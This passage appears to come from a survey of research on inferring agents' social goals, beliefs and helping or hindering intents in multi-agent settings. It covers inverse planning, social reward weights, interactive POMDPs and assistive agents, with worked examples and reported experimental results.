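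The coach also models only members' intents and leaves out their beliefs about the parts of the scene they can't see. A firefighter who walks past the campsite, where one rescuer is enough, may have chosen another site or may think the police officer has already rescued the people there. The coach's model treats both as a change of subgoal, but telling the firefighter that people are still waiting there would solve the problem only in the second case.

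## Goals that are about another agent's goals

In the box and flood tasks, every subgoal is a place to go or a thing to carry. A firefighter's goal of helping the police officer is neither, because where he wants to go depends on what she is trying to do.

Suppose Alice is crossing a park. One day she heads for a flower bed, and Rob drags a bench out of her way. The next day she heads for a tree, and he clears the path to the tree. A reward for Alice reaching the flower bed explains the first day, but it predicts that Rob will steer her back to the flowers on the second. An observer who allows only rewards over objects and places has to assign Rob a new reward whenever Alice changes her mind. "Rob wants Alice to get what she wants" explains both days and predicts what he will do when she wants something new. The observer also needs to know Alice's goal if Rob wants to hinder her, because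 where he puts the bench depends on where she is going.

The argument works only if Alice's goal varies. If she wants the flowers in every recording, the two explanations predict the same behaviour. The argument is also weaker for competition, since two people who want to move the same chair to different rooms will pull against each other even if neither cares what the other gets. But some rivals also want the other person to do badly. If Rob turns down 3 points for himself because the same move would give Alice 5, a reward that covers only his own gains can't explain his choice.

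### A weight on another agent's reward

A *social reward* adds the other agent's reward to an agent's own, multiplied by a weight:

$$R_{\text{Rob}}=u_{\text{Rob}}+w\,R_{\text{Alice}}$$

Here $u_{\text{Rob}}$ is Rob's private reward. A positive $w$ makes him help, a negative one makes him hinder, and at zero he ignores her. If he loses 1 point by moving the bench and she gains 4, he moves it when $w$ is above 0.25. If he loses 1 point by blocking her path and she loses 4, he blocks it when $w$ is below −0.25. The rival who turned down 3 points must have a weight below −0.6.

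Rob leaves the bench alone at any weight between −0.25 and 0.25, so a mild friend and a mild enemy look the same. Even a devoted friend can look indifferent. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) show this in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* with an animated robot that wants to help its companion but has nothing to do, because the companion is already where it wants to be.

### Working back from movements to goals and weights

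*Inverse planning* infers an agent's goals by finding those that would have led a reasonable planner to make the observed movements. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), extended it to social goals. Their setting is a maze with a flower, a tree and two agents, Small and Large. Small wants to reach either the flower or the tree. Large may want one of these too, or may want to help or hinder Small, in which case its reward is

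$$R_L=\rho\;\mathbb{E}_{a_S}[R_S]-c(a_L)$$

where $\rho$ is the weight, $c(a_L)$ is the cost of Large's own action, and the average runs over what Small is likely to do. The inference has four steps:

1. For each goal Small might have, compute how Small would act if Large moved more or less at random.
2. For each goal and weight Large might have, compute how Large would act given that prediction of Small.
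3. For each combination, multiply its starting probability by the probability of all the observed moves.
4. Add up the results over Small's goals and the possible weights to get the probability of each of Large's goals.

The observer has to infer both agents' goals together. For example, suppose that Large is equally likely to be helping or hindering, and pushes Small towards the flower with probability 0.6 if this serves Large's purpose and 0.1 if it works against it. If we see only the push, helping and hindering stay at 0.5 each, because the push helps if Small wants the flower and hinders if Small wants the tree. But suppose Small had already taken a step towards the flower, which makes it 80% likely that Small wants the flower. The probability that Large is helping is then

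$$0.8\times\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.2\times\frac{0.1}{0.7}\approx0.71$$

After three such steps, it would be about 0.85. Large did the same thing each time, and only the evidence about Small changed.

Ullman and colleagues compared the model with the judgements of 20 adults. They made 24 animated scenarios and stopped each at four points, which gave 96 clips. Large could push Small and, in half the scenarios, a boulder. After each clip, participants chose a goal for each agent and rated their confidence. The alternative model used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and how fast Large was approaching the flower. Ullman and colleagues fitted it to the participants' answers. The table shows how closely each model's probabilities for Large's goals correlated with the average judgements.

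| Judgement about Large | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping as opposed to hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Visual cues were enough to identify goals about places, but they were much less useful for telling helping from hindering. The cue model often gave the two about even odds when people were sure which it was. It also generalised poorly to new scenes. When it was fitted to scenarios without a boulder, its correlation with people's judgements of scenarios with a boulder was only 0.42. After the full videos, the most probable goal under inverse planning was the one participants favoured in 23 of 24 scenarios.

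The cue model was a rather weak baseline because none of its ten cues recorded whether Small was getting closer to the goal it had been approaching, which is an obvious sign of help. Its failure therefore doesn't show that a better set of cues would also fail, though any cue that measures progress toward Small's goal already relies on a guess about what that goal is.

The inverse planning model also differed from people's judgements in one case, where Large gave Small a single push when Small was already next to the flower. People took this as strong evidence of helping, but it was not strong evidence under the model, because a helper could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help with efforts that will probably fail, whereas the model's helper acts only if Small has some chance of a worthwhile reward.

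### When each agent cares about the other's reward

In this maze only Large can have a social goal. If both agents have one, each reward contains the other:

$$R_1=u_1+w_1R_2,\qquad R_2=u_2+w_2R_1$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives $R_1=u_1+w_1u_2+w_1w_2R_1$, and therefore

$$R_1=\frac{u_1+w_1u_2}{1-w_1w_2},\qquad R_2=\frac{u_2+w_2u_1}{1-w_1w_2}$$

Suppose an outcome is worth 1 point to the first agent privately and 2 to the second, and both weights are 0.5. Then $R_1=2/0.75\approx2.67$ and $R_2=2.5/0.75\approx3.33$. Both exceed the private values because each agent is pleased when the other is.

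As the product $w_1w_2$ approaches 1, this feedback makes the rewards very large. With both weights at 0.9, the rewards are 14.7 and 15.3, and at 0.99 they are about 150 each. With both weights at exactly 1, the equations $R_1=1+R_2$ and $R_2=2+R_1$ have no solution, because together they imply that 0 equals 3. With both at 1.2, the rewards become negative, at −7.7 and −7.3, even though the agents like each other and both gain something. Two agents who hate each other have the same problem, because two negative weights also have a positive product.

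When the product of the weights is below 1, the loop makes the first agent's reward $u_1+w_1u_2$ multiplied by a positive number. The agent therefore ranks outcomes as it would if its concern for the other agent covered only that agent's private reward, but its preferences are stronger. The multiplier is 1.3 when both weights are 0.5 and 5.3 when both are 0.9. For a noisy chooser, a larger multiplier has the same effect as a higher $\beta$, so an observer could mistake strong mutual concern for careful decision-making. If the cost of acting lies outside the loop, as it does in Ullman and colleagues' formula, strong mutual concern would also lead the agents to go to almost any trouble for each other.

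One way to avoid the problem is to stop the nesting at a fixed depth. *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) does this for robots that estimate one another's rewards. At level 0, an agent has only physical goals, such as reaching a landmark. At level 1, it has a social goal but assumes that others have only physical ones. At level 2, it assumes that others have level-1 social goals, and so on. In the example with weights of 0.5, the rewards grow as follows.

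| Level | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.125 |
| No limit | 2.67 | 3.33 |

Each level adds only one multiplication and one addition, so the rewards at any level are finite whatever the weights. With both weights at 1, the two rewards would be 3 and 3 at level 1, 4 and 5 at level 2, and 6 and 6 at level 3. They keep growing with each level, so their size depends on the depth the researcher chooses.

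With three agents, the depth also affects what they want. Suppose Alice cares about Rob and Rob cares about Carol, each with a weight of 0.5. At level 1 Alice ignores Carol, but at level 2 she gives Carol's private reward a weight of 0.25. As Tejwani and colleagues point out, a level-1 agent can help someone, but not someone whose goal is to help a third person.

### Social goals in a physical world

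Pushing is simple in Ullman and colleagues' maze, because Large always succeeds. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *PHASE*, introduced 500 animations in which two agents of varying size and strength move under simulated physics. Each agent sees only what is in front of it, and a weak one may fail to shift an object until the other joins in. Agent $i$ has the reward

$$R_i=(1-|\alpha_{ij}|)\,R(s,g_i)+\alpha_{ij}\,R(s,g_j)+C(a_i)$$

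where $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the two agents' physical goals, $C$ accounts for the cost of acting, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 for helping, −1 for hindering and 0 otherwise. The weight applies to the other's physical goal, so there is no loop. It is also all or nothing, which means that a helper has no goal of its own.

Netanyahu and colleagues' inference method, SIMPLE, starts with 15 guesses about both agents' goals, weights and strengths. It simulates the scene under each guess and compares the resulting paths with those in the video. It then picks a stretch of the video, favouring those where the paths differ most, proposes a new guess from that stretch, and keeps or rejects it depending largely on how well it fits the whole video. It does this six times. The table shows the accuracy on 100 test videos, where the agents' relationship is friendly, neutral or adversarial.

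| Observer | Goals | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| People, most common answer | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SIMPLE | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Graph neural network | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Scoring the group's most common answer hides individual mistakes. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge the test videos and averaged each person's accuracy. With 36 goals to choose from, the average participant got 78% of the goals and 89% of the relations right. The gap between SIMPLE and an individual person is therefore much smaller than the 2021 figures suggest.

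Ying and colleagues compared SIMPLE with a newer graph network, Google's vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a version of inverse planning that ignored physics and used only facts such as "the object is on the landmark". SIMPLE was the most accurate for both goals and relations. Its probabilities correlated best with the spread of human answers, at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations, while the other models' correlations were below 0.6. The answers from two random halves of the participants correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relations.

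Physics mattered most when two agents dragged the same object towards different landmarks. Their movements can look like teamwork because both move along with the object, and the graph network misidentified the agents' relation in every such video. SIMPLE got it right in 91% of them, but it identified only 59% of the goals, against 76% for people, and often mistook a competitor for a hinderer. An agent that wants the object at the red landmark may pull in the same direction and just as hard as one that only wants to keep it from the yellow landmark.

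The list of 36 goals also limits what these scores can show about social goals. It describes hindering as, for example, keeping the blue object away from the yellow landmark, which is a goal about an object and a place. An observer could give that answer without considering which agent's plan it blocks. The relation scores are better evidence because they require judging how the two agents' goals relate.

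SIMPLE also has an advantage over its rivals because it uses the same kind of planner and physics engine that produced the videos, while the neural networks had to learn the agents' habits from examples. Viewers found the animations plausible, rating them 3.98 out of 5 for human-like behaviour, against 4.06 for versions in which people controlled the agents. But SIMPLE's accuracy on generated videos may overstate how well it would do with real people, who don't plan the way its planner does. It also considers only cases in which at most one agent has a social goal, which excludes two friends who are each trying to help the other.

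### Relationships that one weight misses

Tejwani and colleagues distinguish five kinds of interaction: cooperation, conflict, competition, coercion and exchange. A positive or negative weight on the other agent's reward covers only cooperation and conflict. In competition, as they define it, an agent adds the other's estimated reward if the other seems cooperative and subtracts it if the other seems hostile. An exchange requires both agents to be willing. With these definitions, a robot can take part in an interaction without having seen an example of it. People's judgements of which interaction was taking place agreed closely with the model's output.

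Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, raise a different objection to a single weight. Coworkers may care a great deal about one another's success and still not want to bite from the same burrito. Chen and colleagues treat the two people as one planner and add a cost of discomfort:

$$\text{discomfort}(a)=\text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^\gamma$$

$I$ is how intimate the relationship is, $\text{risk}(a)$ is how much an action exposes the two people to each other, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly closeness reduces the discomfort. With $\gamma=1$, an action of risk 4 causes 3 points of discomfort for a fairly formal pair ($I=0.25$) and 1 point for a close pair ($I=0.75$). An observer who sees two people share a burrito bite for bite can conclude that they are close, are very hungry, or have no knife nearby.

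In six experiments with 1,554 participants, people read short stories and judged what the pair wanted, how close they were, or how hard it would have been to avoid the contact. The model's predictions correlated with the average judgements at about 0.99. A version without discomfort couldn't explain how relationships changed the judgements, and one with only discomfort didn't account for the effects of hunger and effort. Chen and colleagues did not test a model with a weight on the other's welfare, so the experiments show that relationships matter but don't rule out that such a weight could explain their effect.

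### Another agent's intent as a change in what a goal is worth

An agent's goals can depend on another's without any concern for how the other fares. In a restaurant with one free table, a second couple heading for it makes it less attractive, whether or not you wish them well. Qi and Zhu (2018), in *Intent-aware Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each possible goal $k$ of agent $i$ the value

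$$u_i(k)=\theta_{ik,ik}+\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_l\theta_{ik,jl}\;p(g_j=l\mid h)$$

The first term is what the goal is worth by itself. Each $\theta_{ik,jl}$ is how much that value changes if agent $j$ is pursuing goal $l$, and $p(g_j=l\mid h)$ is the estimated probability of that given the movements so far, $h$. Suppose two buildings are each worth 5 points to a surveillance drone. A building's value falls by 4 if another drone is going there and rises by 1 if that drone is going to the other building. If the other drone has a 70% chance of heading for building A, then A is worth $5-4\times0.7+1\times0.3=2.5$ and B is worth $5-4\times0.3+1\times0.7=4.5$, so the first drone should go to B.

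In Qi and Zhu's simulation, three drones had to spot people entering buildings. The drones knew one another's positions but not their goals. They learned the values in $\theta$ by trial and error, with a reward for each entry they saw and a penalty for each one they all missed. After training with five buildings, they saw 59% of entries, compared with 31% for drones that followed any person in sight and 24% for a recurrent network. In a new scene with four buildings, they saw 77%. Covering three different buildings at a time would catch about 60% of entries with five buildings and 75% with four, so the drones had learned little beyond spreading out. The recurrent network had not learned even that, and sent all three drones to the same building.

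A table like this could also describe Rob in the park, but it would need a separate entry for each combination of Alice's goal and Rob's possible response. A social weight is a single number that applies even to goals Alice has never had before, as long as Rob can plan for them.

### Learning the weights from demonstrations

Most of these systems do not learn to imitate anyone. Ullman and colleagues' model and SIMPLE are given the planner, the list of goals and the form of the social reward, so they only have to infer which combination fits the behavior they observe. Tejwani and colleagues specify what kind of interaction their robots should seek. Qi and Zhu's drones do learn, but from rewards. The neural networks in the PHASE comparisons were trained on recordings labeled with goals and relations, and they output labels rather than policies.

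Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, learn both private rewards and weights from unlabelled demonstrations. In a group of $n$ agents, agent $i$ has the reward

$$R_i=r_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}r_k$$

where $r_i$ is its private reward and $\lambda_i$ its level of altruism. The weight applies to the others' private rewards, so again there is no loop. For two agents, a level of 1 for both gives them identical rewards, while −1 for both makes the game a pure contest.

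Their main method first estimates how each agent behaves and how uncertain that estimate is, then looks for private rewards and altruism levels that would make the behaviour close to optimal. It recovered both accurately when the demonstrations showed the same agents in different groups. They also tried it on the soup-making game Overcooked, with antisocial cooks.

Separating the two parts matters when a machine has to help one of these cooks. Suppose Rob likes delivering soup and dislikes it when Alice does. An assistant trained on his overall reward would get in Alice's way. If his private reward is separated from his spite, the assistant can help him deliver soup and leave her alone. Villin and Dimitrakakis found that attempts to produce altruistic behaviour from rewards that mixed the two parts could result in hostile policies.

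The method assumes that agents know one another's private rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. The first assumption fits two people who have cooked together for years better than it fits two strangers, who would have to work out what each other wants while they cook.

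## Agents who infer one another's intents

Two strangers in a kitchen have to guess what the other wants, and they can guess wrong. The same can happen in the box game. Suppose Rob is happy to carry whichever box Alice wants, and she wants the left one but first steps right by mistake. Rob sees this, heads right, and doesn't see her turn round because his back is to her. The recording then shows Rob walking away from the box Alice wants, even though he is trying to help. A learner that looks only for lasting rewards may conclude that he likes the right-hand box. A learner that looks for subgoals can correctly infer that he is heading right but, like the coach in the flood task, it has no model of his mistaken belief about what Alice wants.

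The main reason to infer beliefs as well as goals is that people respond to the intents they think others have, and they can be wrong. Equilibrium models exclude such errors because in an equilibrium every agent's expectations of the others are correct. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011; first appeared in 2005) add that there can be multiple equilibria, and that an equilibrium doesn't specify what an agent should do if it expects the others to depart from it.

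An agent with a false belief about another's goal can also hinder the other while trying to help. In an example from *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024), David puts a book on a desk and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. She may be hindering him on purpose, or she may be trying to help because she mistakenly believes he wanted it there. The paper includes 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 simulated scenes like this one. Several combinations of beliefs and goals often fit a scene equally well, so each question states or implies most of the beliefs and goals and asks about the remaining one.

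Some evidence suggests that people's choices depend on the intents they infer. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had about 200 people play a treasure hunt. At each step, participants could search for themselves or, for a lower price, watch a second player who knew where to find a necessary amulet. A model that inferred the second player's goal and compared the value of watching with that of searching predicted how long people watched, with a correlation of 0.83. A version that assumed both players had the same goal fitted poorly. The second player was a program that didn't react to the participants, so the experiment tested only the participants' inferences about the other player.

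### Levels of reasoning

If Rob predicts Alice while Alice predicts Rob, the researcher has to decide where the chain of predictions stops. A common answer is to give each agent a level. A *level-0* agent ignores its partner's intent. A *level-1* agent predicts what a level-0 partner would do and responds to that, a *level-2* agent does the same for a level-1 partner, and so on:

$$\pi_i^{(k)}(s)=\arg\max_{a_i}\,Q\big(s,\ a_i,\ \pi_j^{(k-1)}(s)\big)$$

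Suppose two boxes remain, with Alice nearer the left one and Rob nearer the right one. At level 0, each goes to the nearest box.

| Level | Alice expects Rob to go | Alice goes | Rob expects Alice to go | Rob goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no prediction | left | no prediction | right |
| 1 | right | right | left | left |
| 2 | left | left | right | right |

Deeper reasoning helps only if it fits the partner. A level-1 Rob meets a level-0 Alice at the left box, but a level-2 Rob misses her because he expects her to come to him. Two level-1 agents also miss each other, because each goes to the other's box.

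*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng et al., 2026) measured this effect in language-model agents. Each agent predicted its partner's action at a fixed level, then chose its own. In a repeated game, the pair earned 5 points whenever they picked different options, up to a total of 75. In two navigation tasks they had to get past each other on a small grid, and in Overcooked they had to make soup. The table gives the range of average results across pairings, with failed runs counted as the maximum time.

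| Task | Levels one apart | Levels equal or two apart |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game, remembering one round (points) | 75 | 0 |
| Repeated game, with running totals (points) | 75 | 0 to 22 |
| Navigation, wider grid (steps, at most 30) | 5.9 to 6.1 | 23.4 to 30 |
| Navigation, narrower grid (steps, at most 30) | 7.1 to 8.1 | 29.9 to 30 |
| Overcooked (steps, at most 100) | 43.8 to 51.0 | 83.5 to 100 |

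The differences are very large, partly because the tasks penalize agents for repeating the same choice and prevent them from talking. Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's level. It keeps three imaginary partners, at levels 0, 1 and 2, and compares their predictions with the real partner's actions. In one version, it relies on whichever imaginary partner has made the fewest mistakes. In another, every mistake multiplies an imaginary partner's weight by $e^{-1}\approx0.37$. They report that this agent coordinated well with different types of partner. In the two-box example, it could never tell a level-0 Alice from a level-2 Alice, since both go left, but Rob's best response to both is the same, so it wouldn't need to.

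### Interactive partially observable Markov decision processes

The levels above assume that Rob knows what Alice wants and what she can see. When he is unsure of either, he needs a probability for each possibility and a way to revise it. For a single agent with a limited view, the standard model is a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the states it might be in, called its belief, and chooses actions by that belief. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's *interactive* version adds a model of the other agent to the state. Rob's belief then covers combinations

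$$(s,\ b_A,\ \theta_A)$$

where $s$ is the physical state, $b_A$ is what Alice believes, and $\theta_A$ contains her reward function and abilities. At level 1, her belief is about the physical state only. At level 2, it also covers a level-1 set of possibilities about Rob.

The framework assumes that agents can't see one another's beliefs and, as in BTIL and DTIL, can influence one another only through what the others observe. An agent's model of another agent doesn't have to include any reasoning. It can be as simple as a rule that every action is chosen equally often, and BTIL's rule for how a teammate changes target would also count as one of these simple models.

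After acting and making an observation $o_R$, Rob updates his belief as follows:

$$b_R'(s',b_A',\theta_A)\ \propto\ \sum_{s,\,b_A}b_R(s,b_A,\theta_A)\sum_{a_A}P(a_A\mid b_A,\theta_A)\;P(s'\mid s,a_R,a_A)\;P(o_R\mid s',a_R,a_A)\;P(b_A'\mid b_A,a_R,a_A,s')$$

For each possibility he held before, he does four things:

1. He predicts Alice's action from what she believed and wanted.
2. He works out how the two actions would have changed the physical state.
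3. He checks how well this explains what he observed.
4. He works out what Alice would have observed, and how her own belief would have changed.

An ordinary belief update lacks the first and fourth steps. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate their framework with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. A player loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, gains 10 for opening the prize's door, and loses 1 for listening. A listener hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Whenever either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. The other player can tell which door was opened from its creak with 90% accuracy, and hears a false creak from each side 5% of the time when nobody has opened a door.

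Suppose Rob hears a growl from the left twice. If the tiger hasn't moved in between, it is on the left with probability 0.97, and opening the right-hand door gains him 6.7 points on average. If Alice opened a door just before the second growl, only that growl is evidence of where the tiger is now. The probability is then 0.85, and opening the right-hand door would lose him 6.5 points on average.

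Suppose that Rob also heard the right-hand door creak with the second growl. If Alice started listening when he did, she had heard only one growl, so she was at most 85% sure of the tiger's position. A sensible player needs to be at least 90% sure to open a door, so the creak must have been false, and Rob can open the right-hand door. But if Alice had been listening before he arrived, he might give even odds that she had heard enough to open it. The creak then makes it about 92% likely that she opened it, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 86%, and Rob should listen again. He heard the same sounds in both cases, but his best move differs because it depends on what he thinks Alice believed.

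### How the number of models grows

This precision takes a lot of computation. If Rob considers five possible targets for Alice, at level 1 he must solve five planning problems to predict what she would do. At level 2, each of the five possible Alices is considering five possible Robs, which makes 25 problems, and at level 3 there are 125. In general, with at most $M$ models at each level, a level-$l$ agent must solve on the order of $M^l$ single-agent problems, each of which is already hard when the agent has a limited view.

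Without a limit on how deeply agents model one another, no program can compute the exact solution, because Rob's model of Alice would contain her model of him, which would contain the model he is trying to build. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to the proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will finish (the halting problem). With a limit, Rob can compute a plan, but he may fail to predict a partner who reasons more deeply than he does.

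Nested inference also needs a more complex kind of model. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives the example of Zoe, who hopes to run into Ali at a bar. After meeting him at one, she infers where he probably works and picks a bar near there the next day. A single Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them) can't represent this, because her second choice depends on the result of her own inference. The paper's solution is a programming language called memo, in which one agent's reasoning can be a step in another's.

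### Inverse reinforcement learning via theory of mind

Most demonstrations don't include what the demonstrators believed about one another. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) propose reconstructing these beliefs before inferring rewards. They argue that team members may be strangers, may misjudge one another because human behaviour is noisy, and keep adapting as they learn more. A method that assumes everyone knows everyone else's rewards from the start doesn't account for any of this.

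Their method, MIRL-ToM, has four steps:

1. The researcher lists a few candidate reward functions, called profiles, that a team member might attribute to a teammate.
2. The program replays each recording and works out, at every step, how probable each profile would have seemed to someone watching the teammate. If $b(m)$ is the probability of profile $m$, an action $a$ changes it to $b'(m)\propto P(a\mid m)\,b(m)$.
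3. For one team member at a time, the program guesses a reward function and simulates that member planning with a teammate who behaves as the beliefs from step 2 predict.
4. It compares how often things such as searches and rescues happen in the simulations and in the recordings, adjusts the reward function, and returns to step 3.

For example, suppose a medic gives equal probability to three profiles for an explorer: helpful, obstructive and aimless. The medic calls for help and the explorer comes closer, which has probability 0.6 under the helpful profile, 0.05 under the obstructive one and 0.2 under the aimless one. The probability of the helpful profile rises to 0.71, and after a second such move to 0.89. In step 3, the simulated medic therefore relies on the explorer more as the mission goes on, without needing a change in its reward function. Given these beliefs, each member's rewards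 can also be learned separately, without searching for a joint equilibrium.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated search and rescue. A medic and an explorer search a grid for victims, the medic treats them, and the two must stand in the same place to evacuate a victim. The demonstrations were 16 missions of 25 steps in which the two knew each other's rewards, but the learner wasn't told this. The table shows the total difference between learned and demonstrated behaviour over all the features, such as the number of searches, treatments and evacuations, so lower is better.

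| What the learner assumes about the teammate | Medic | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true rewards | 4.52 | 3.06 |
| Infers them from: true, opposite, random | 7.53 | 2.13 |
| Infers them from: task only, helping only, random | 4.50 | 1.26 |
| Always assumes opposite rewards | did not settle | did not settle |
| For comparison: no learning, true rewards | 2.38 | 2.25 |
| For comparison: no learning, opposite rewards | 30.55 | 14.84 |

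Agents' choices are partly random, so even agents with the true rewards differ from the recordings by more than 2. Small differences between the methods therefore mean little. The failure with opposite rewards is more informative, because it shows that a badly wrong assumption about what one agent believes can ruin the estimate of what that agent wants. A medic who expects the explorer to avoid evacuations can't plan one, because an evacuation requires both agents. No reward function for the medic then reproduces the recorded evacuations, and the estimates keep swinging from one round to the next.

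MIRL-ToM recovered behaviour better than it recovered rewards. The explorer's true reward function gives a weight of 0.50 to evacuations and 0.25 to approaching a teammate who calls. When the candidate profiles included the true one, MIRL-ToM estimated these weights as 0.17 and 0.62, reversing their order. The resulting explorer still behaved much like the real one.

In a second test, the demonstrators started out unsure of each other's rewards and had to learn them. The learned agents again behaved similarly, with differences of 2.55 for the medic and 2.63 for the explorer. The method was designed for this case, but Wu and colleagues didn't run a learner that assumes known rewards on the same recordings, so we can't tell how much modelling the beliefs helped. They used simulated demonstrators because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's. They also say that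 the results depend heavily on the initial list of profiles.

### When the observer is also a participant

The learner in MIRL-ToM only observes, but a robot working with Alice has to infer her intent while its own actions affect the scene. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem this causes in earlier work.

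Their system, CLIPS, assumes that a person with a goal $g$ makes a joint plan $\pi$ for both of them, follows their own part, and expects the assistant to do the rest. For someone watching from outside, both agents' actions are evidence of the plan, so each step contributes the factor

$$P(a^h,a^r\mid s,\pi)$$

where $a^h$ is the human's action and $a^r$ the assistant's. If an assistant uses this formula itself, it treats its own behaviour as evidence of what the person wants.

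Suppose the person wants either a gem lying in the open or a gem behind a locked door, with equal probability, and has walked in a direction that suits both. If they wanted the locked gem, their plan would have the assistant fetch a key, and it would stand still at any given step only 20% of the time. If they wanted the open gem, it would stand still 80% of the time. The assistant, unsure what to do, waits for three steps. By the formula, the probability that the person wants the open gem becomes

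$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3+0.2^3}\approx0.985$$

The assistant is now almost certain that it isn't needed, so it keeps waiting, and each step of waiting makes it more certain. But it stood still because it was unsure, which has nothing to do with the person's goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' remedy is to treat the assistant's actions as interventions, which they write as $\mathbf{do}(a^r)$. The assistant still takes into account how its actions change the state, but each step now contributes only the probability of the human's action:

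$$P(a^h\mid s,\pi)$$

In the example, the probability stays at 0.5. If the person then walks up to the locked door and waits there, that is evidence, even if they are waiting because the assistant did nothing. Similarly, a robot learning from recordings to imitate a human helper should use both people's actions to infer their plan, but once it takes the helper's place, it should no longer treat its own actions as evidence of the plan.

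CLIPS also uses what the person says. A language model scores how likely an instruction such as "Can you pass me the red key?" would be under each possible plan. The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over the plans that remain plausible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with four gems, keys and doors, and on 25 household tasks.

| Method | Puzzles: probability given to the true goal | Puzzles: relative plan length | Household: probability given to the true goal | Household: relative plan length |
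|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not measured | not tested | not tested |
| People | 0.67 | not measured | not tested | not tested |

In the puzzles, the system's estimates of the goal had a correlation of 0.93 with the average judgement of 100 people. These results are good evidence for combining words with actions. They don't show how much the remedy helps, because the comparison doesn't include a version that makes the error. Including one would have been useful, since the error would arise when the assistant stands still while the person moves and speaks, as happened in these tests.

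An assistant can also help before it is sure of the goal. The household robot in *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) keeps several guesses about a person's goal and looks for steps that would be useful under most of them. Suppose it has seen someone take out forks but is unsure which table they are setting. Handing over the plates might save 4 steps and be useful with probability 0.95, for an expected saving of 3.8. Putting them on the dining table might save 6 steps but be right only half the time, for an expected saving of 3. The robot therefore hands over the plates. In tests with human and programmed players, the robot helped more than the alternatives Puig and colleagues tried.

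NOPA guesses the person's goals with a neural network that compares the current state of the home with its state at the start. If the robot has carried a plate to the table, the comparison includes that change, so the robot could again mistake its own work for a sign of what the person wants. The robot then drops any goal that doesn't fit what the person does next, which limits the effect of such a mistake.

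### Making nested inference cheaper

CLIPS avoids the $M^l$ problem by assuming a joint plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people who share a goal often think about what "we" should do and don't need to model each other's models. This assumption fits an assistant and the person it serves, but it wouldn't fit two drivers who each want to go first.

Another option is to simplify the assumptions about what the other agent can see. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent's behavior as if that agent saw the full state, which removes the need to track its hidden beliefs about the world. The computation needed for these predictions then grows only in proportion to the depth of reasoning and the number of steps planned ahead, and the whole planning problem takes polynomial time. The approximation works well when the other agent has good sensors. It would fail when Rob has his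 back to Alice, because his error comes entirely from what he didn't see.

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) keeps the nested beliefs but represents each one by a limited number of random samples. The difficulty is that few of the samples may be close to the truth. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, train neural networks to choose better samples. Training starts at the lowest level:

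1. Simulate agents that ignore one another's intents, and train a network to guess their goals from their actions.
2. Simulate agents that use this network to infer one another's goals, and train a second network on their behaviour.
3. When observing new agents, let the networks propose a few explanations, and use a planner to work out how well each one accounts for the actions.

In their first test, Alice wants to put two particular blocks out of ten next to each other, and Bob, who doesn't know which two, wants to either help or hinder her. Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has two, which makes 90 combinations. To tell whether Bob is helping, an observer must work out what Bob thinks Alice is doing. With only 6 proposals, Jha and colleagues' method was about as accurate as checking all 90. The network's best guess about Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time, but the method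 still worked because the planner could discard the bad proposals as long as there was a good one among them.

In the second test, three cars met at a junction where buildings and other cars blocked the drivers' views. Using 9 proposals worked about as well as using all 72. In one scene, the green car's driver wanted to turn left and inferred that the red car's driver hadn't seen the green car. The method correctly predicted that the green car's driver would honk. A neural network trained to predict actions directly never predicted a honk correctly, and its accuracy fell as the cars came closer together and the drivers had to take more account of one another. The method still did better with four cars, and also when one driver paid no attention to the others. In both tests, however, the simulated agents reasoned just as the method assumes, and Jha and colleagues considered reasoning only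 up to level 2.

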